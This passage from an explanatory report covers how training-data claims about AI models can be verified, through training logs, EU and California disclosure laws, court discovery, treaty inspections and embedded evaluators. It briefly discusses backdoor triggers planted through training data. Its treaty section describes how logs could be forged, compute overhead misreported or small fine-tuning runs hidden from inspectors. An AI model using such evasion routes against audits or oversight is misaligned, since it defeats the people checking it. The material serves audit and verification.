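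Hidden triggers are the hardest case. If one query in a million contains the trigger, a test with 10,000 ordinary queries has about a 1% chance of including it. The log might contain the documents that planted the behaviour, but the auditor would have to recognize them among millions of others, and if the model acquired the behaviour through subliminal learning, they may contain nothing recognizable. The auditor can still combine the log with tests. The log shows which names, phrases and sources were in the training data, and the auditor can use them to choose test prompts. If a test produces a strange response, the auditor can test earlier checkpoints to find the training segment in which it first appeared, then examine the batches from that segment.

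## Practice: what laws, courts and treaty proposals ask of training records

The EU and California require developers to publish summaries of their training data, and courts order searches of stored datasets. These records usually don't settle whether a claim about the training data is true, so the outcome depends on who has to prove it. Only some proposals for AI treaties include a replay check, in which inspectors would rerun parts of the training from the log.

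### Public summaries in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model to publish a summary of the content used to train it. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers all stages of training, including fine-tuning, and has these main entries:

- **Size.** For text, the provider ticks one of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more.
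- **Public datasets.** The provider names each dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, and describes the rest in general terms.
- **Licensed and private data.** The provider states whether it has licences from rightsholders and for what kinds of media. It names other private datasets only if they are already publicly known.
- **Scraped websites.** The provider lists the top 10% of domain names, ranked by how much content it took from each. Small companies can list fewer.
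- **Synthetic data.** The provider names any model on the market that generated training data for it, and gives some information about other models it used for this, including its own unreleased ones.

This is a loose dataset claim, because a great many training histories fit any one summary. The top of the middle size range is 10,000 times the bottom. OPEN-1B's roughly 380 billion tokens fall within that range, and so would a run 20 times as long. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model and becomes its provider reports only the data it added and names the original model, so its summary contains little information about the earlier training.

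The summary can't support an exclusion claim either. If a developer scraped a million domains, 900,000 of them need not appear on the list, so a publisher learns very little from not finding its website there. The European Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped a particular domain. The AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, may check whether a provider filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used a specific work.

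The entry on synthetic data is useful because a model can pick up traits from the model that wrote its training text. But the entry leaves out the use of AI to "clean or enrich" existing data, and it is unclear whether a faithful paraphrase counts as enrichment.

The duty has applied to new models since August 2025. Providers of older models have until August 2027, and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can also evaluate models and restrict their access to the market. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests to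 providers on 24 August and has opened a channel for whistleblowers. An employee who knows about an undeclared dataset may be more likely to expose a false summary than someone who only reads the summary.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a "high-level summary" of their datasets on twelve topics, according to Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The statute's topics include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and whether the data contain copyrighted material or personal information. If a developer discloses that its data contain copyrighted material, an author still can't tell whether a particular book is included. A developer that reported no personal information would be making a very broad exclusion claim, but it doesn't have to publish any record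 that would let others test it.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law. In March 2026, a federal court refused to suspend it while the case continued. According to Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator*, the court found only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief, and did not rule that the law is constitutional. xAI appealed, and observers expected the appeals court's opinion before the end of 2026, according to CAIDP's guide to the case, *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*.

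### The right to erasure

Since 2018, Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has let people require an organisation to erase their personal data on certain grounds, such as when they have withdrawn consent and the organisation has no other legal basis for using the data. The article does not mention AI models. A developer can delete a record from a stored dataset without a training log. Whether the right also extends to the model depends on whether its weights contain personal data. If it does extend to the model, the developer may have to make an exclusion claim about the model it now offers.

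A developer that retrains a model from scratch could support the claim that the model was "trained without this record" with a log of the new run, provided the log is complete and the batches are real. The developer can't support the claim in the same way by adjusting the old weights, because the claim is about how the model was trained, not the weights themselves.

Once a developer erases a person's record from the log, nobody can replay the training steps that used it, because a replay needs the exact batch. If the record appeared once in each of 20 passes through the data, erasing it makes 20 steps impossible to check. A sealed hash of the record can remain, but an auditor can't recompute a step from it. An auditor could instead replay those steps before the deletion. Article 17 also makes exceptions for data that an organisation needs for legal claims or must process under a legal obligation,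 so a law that required training logs might allow developers to keep them intact.

*Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (Cen, Ismael and Zheng, 2026) describes a similar conflict over chat records. The New York Times sued Microsoft and OpenAI for copyright infringement and wanted records of what ChatGPT had written. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep output logs it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had erased. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds and lost. The two sides later agreed that the general duty would end in September 2025, but that OpenAI would keep the logs it had already saved.

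### Training data in court

A copyright claimant has an easier task than an auditor checking a developer's claim about its dataset, because the claimant has to show that the developer copied particular works but needn't account for the rest of the data. Even so, claimants have had difficulty getting the evidence.

In the New York Times case, OpenAI refused to hand over its training data but let the publishers search it on two virtual machines that OpenAI controlled. In November 2024, after the publishers had spent more than 150 hours searching, their programs and results disappeared from one machine. The publishers blamed OpenAI's engineers, and OpenAI blamed improper use of the machine. OpenAI recovered much of the material but not the folder structure or file names, so the publishers could no longer rely on it to trace where their articles had been used. They then asked OpenAI to admit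 or deny using individual works, and OpenAI said this amounted to nearly 500 million requests.

The parties settled on searches for the publishers' web addresses and for six-word sequences from their articles. Cen and colleagues note that these searches can miss articles that other sites republished, paraphrased or quoted only briefly. Six-word sequences catch shorter excerpts than the 64-token windows in the earlier sealed-record example, but they also produce more coincidental matches because unrelated articles share many stock phrases.

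A search of stored data also differs from a search of a training log. A stored article may never have entered a batch, because developers filter their data, and an article now missing from storage may have been there during training. A log with authentic batches would show whether an article was used in the run it covers.

*Kadrey v. Meta* shows how much relevant evidence can lie outside any training log. Authors accused Meta of training its Llama models on books from pirate libraries. Even a perfect training log would show only which books entered the batches, not how Meta obtained them. Meta's representative testified that the company could find no evidence of what it had downloaded, but in April 2025 Meta produced a former employee's download logs. The authors learned of a central database of approved data sources only because another document linked to it. A storage folder that Meta did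 not search until September 2025 contained evidence of downloads that Meta had denied. By then the court had already ruled for Meta on the main question, whether the training was fair use.

A developer can often defeat a request for evidence by arguing that the claimant hasn't shown a need for it, when the claimant would need the evidence to show that. Cen and colleagues call this the "privatization of proof" and propose a three-part test for judges:

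1. **Need.** The court refuses access if the claimant can already prove the claim, or couldn't prove it even with everything the developer has.
2. **Proportion.** The court estimates how much the access would benefit the claimant and what risk it would pose to the developer. It compares the ratio with that for a baseline, the least access needed to reproduce the elements of the claim.
3. **Alternatives.** The developer may offer a different form of access if it serves the same purpose and has at least as good a ratio.

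The second step requires that

requested benefit / requested risk ≥ baseline benefit / baseline risk

Suppose, using invented scores, that the baseline is querying the model, which has a benefit of 4 and a risk of 2. A search of the training data with a benefit of 9 and a risk of 3 passes because its ratio of benefit to risk is 3, higher than the baseline's 2. Full copies of the data and weights, with a benefit of 12 and a risk of 12, fail because their ratio is 1.

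Cen and colleagues expect requests for the full data or the weights to fail in a typical publisher's case. A replay check needs both, so a court using this test would rarely order a developer to hand over a whole training log. The court might let a neutral expert replay selected steps on the developer's premises, which would carry less risk. The test's first step would also rule out some requests. For example, if nobody recorded where a paraphrase came from, access to every batch couldn't prove its origin.

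Partial access can be useless for a replay. In a case about software that scored Houston's teachers, a court order gave the teachers' expert far more of the code than any teacher could see, but the expert still couldn't reproduce the scores because each one depended on the data of all the other teachers. Replaying a training step requires far less information, but it can also fail if the optimizer state is missing.

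### Making the developer prove a clean lineage

Copyright cases usually compare a work with an alleged copy. That comparison may fail if a developer trains a model on copyrighted books, uses it to generate synthetic text, and trains a second model on that text. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a rule for such cases, modelled on the American doctrine that bars evidence obtained through an illegal search.

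Under the rule, once a court had found the first model's training unlawful, courts would presume that any model "principally derived" from its outputs or distilled weights is tainted too. The later model's developer could rebut this presumption by proving an independent and lawful lineage, or by showing that it had rebuilt the model to remove the taint. Otherwise copyright owners could take action against commercial use of the model, even if none of its outputs resembled their work.

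This is an exclusion claim that covers derived material. A log could show how much of the training text came from the first model, but only if the developer had recorded which model wrote each document. The developer would also need logs for the other models that supplied text. If every model had learned from two earlier ones, tracing five generations could take 62 more logs. Web pages add text from unknown models, so no developer that uses them can prove that its data contains nothing derived from the first model. The words "principally derived" make the proposal more workable, because a developer might be able to show that the derived share is small.

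The proposal reverses the effect of an inconclusive record. Kong and colleagues argued that a plausible substitute log could create enough doubt to protect a developer from an accuser. Under a presumption of taint, the same doubt would count against the developer. Mukherjee and Chang justify this by arguing that developers control the evidence and can supply it cheaply. That is reasonable for future models, whose developers can commit to their records during training, but harsher for a developer that trained honestly before anyone expected such a rule and didn't keep a log. Mukherjee and Chang cite the legal scholar Mark Lemley's warning that a strict rule could penalise valuable products that infringe nothing, and they argue that a rebuttable presumption and proportionate remedies would reduce this risk.

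### Verifying a treaty

Governments that agree to limit AI development may need to check one another's compliance without trusting one another. In 2023, Yonadav Shavit, a co-author of the paper that introduced proof-of-training-data, studied how a developer could convince an inspector that a training transcript, another name for a training log, describes what the developer's chips did. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* builds on that work. Data centres would keep a registry of transcripts, and inspectors would have short segments replayed in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. In principle, that data centre could report whether a segment matched and nothing else.

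The main example is a ban on training runs above a certain size. Checking compliance requires a claim about computing power, which a log can support more easily than a claim about data. Data forging matters little here, because a substitute batch of the same size takes about the same amount of computation. The greater danger is that a country could invent a log to hide that its chips were training something else.

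Inspectors also have to account for chips that appear in no log. The agreement is safe only if

total computing power − verified use < computing power needed for a violation

The total must include every relevant chip, so inspectors would have to count chips in data centres and track new ones from the factory. They can't ignore small data centres, because a developer may be able to link several of them for one large run. Verified use is also hard to measure. A run that needs 10²⁵ operations may take 1.5 × 10²⁵, because chips often repeat calculations to save memory. A country could falsely claim this overhead and use that third of the operations for something else.

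The table gives the feasibility ratings in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which date from November 2024.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of training transcripts | High | Under 1 year |
| Partial replay in a trusted data centre | Medium | 1–5 years |
| Accounting for all computing power | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Counting chips by physical inspection | High | Under 1 year |
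| Slow connections between small groups of chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Secure monitoring processors attached to chips | Medium | 2–5 years |

The registry is easy to set up, but a country can record false entries as easily as true ones until somebody can replay them. Slowing the connections between groups of chips could help sooner. If each group of, say, 128 chips can exchange only a little data with the rest, the groups can run finished models but can't efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors can check the cables without seeing any code. However, better methods of distributed training could overcome this limit, and inspectors couldn't use it to learn which data a country trains on.

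The paper also suggests that partial replay could verify "practically all properties" of a training run, including its data. That is too optimistic, because partial replay can miss small substitutions and training outside the log.

A ban on certain data would be much harder to verify than a limit on the size of training runs, because fine-tuning on banned data can take very little computation. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token. Fine-tuning a model of 70 billion weights on 300 million tokens of forbidden text therefore takes about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, or some 90 hours on one chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. That is around a hundred-thousandth of a run of 10²⁵ operations, and an accounting system is unlikely to be exact enough to detect it. Inspectors could compare a country's deployed model with the last checkpoint in its log, but that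 wouldn't help if the country kept the fine-tuned copy secret.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two developers have begun giving outsiders access to their daily work. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had received access similar to that of employees. It compared them to examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

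These terms do not make clear whether the evaluators can examine training data. "Employee-like" access could include it, but companies may restrict which employees can see that data. At OpenAI, access depends on the scope agreed with each organisation.

The role of the outside auditors promised to the White House is even less certain. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor of internal controls might confirm that a company keeps training logs but not replay any of them.

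People inside a company can learn things that no log contains by asking engineers about abandoned runs and reading planning documents. They can also learn what the company hoped a dataset would achieve, so they are particularly useful when a capability claim concerns the developer's aims. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* also rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective, partly because inspectors in other fields have long used them.

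People can't check a large dataset by reading it. If six evaluators each read 200 documents a day for 250 days, they would read 300,000, about 0.1% of a dataset of 260 million documents. Their presence would add most to a log's value as evidence if they could choose at short notice which training steps to replay, and could compare the final checkpoint with the model that the company deploys.

### The confidentiality objection

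Developers object that training records are among their most valuable secrets. xAI argued in its suit against California that datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is stronger for a full log than for a summary, because a log also contains the model's weights and reveals how the developer trained it. A rival that obtained the log would not need to repeat the developer's work. Governments may come to guard such information as closely as the locations of their nuclear weapons, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

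Supporters of disclosure answer that the public has an interest in knowing what shaped these systems. According to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026), California's attorney general told the appeals court that AB 2013 gives consumers factual information for choosing between products. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues that without disclosure, large companies control what anyone can learn about their systems. The European Commission tries to protect both interests by requiring less detail about licensed data than about public datasets, and not requiring the exact mix of sources.

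These arguments support publishing a short summary, but not a full log. It is better to let an auditor check the log without publishing it. A developer can seal its records during training and open only the parts that an auditor selects, or allow a replay in a data centre that reports only the result. Cen and colleagues also argue that confidentiality should not automatically block access in court, but they count it as a risk and let developers propose safer forms of access. A developer that considers even these too dangerous could accept an adverse inference, which allows the court to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the developer's case.

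Safeguards can prevent an effective check. In a New Jersey criminal case, the maker of a DNA analysis program offered to let the defence inspect its source code at the prosecutor's office, under video surveillance and with handwritten notes only. The terms also required the defence to have $3 million of insurance and set an automatic $1 million penalty for a breach. The court found that these terms made meaningful review impossible and ordered the company to produce the code under a protective order instead.
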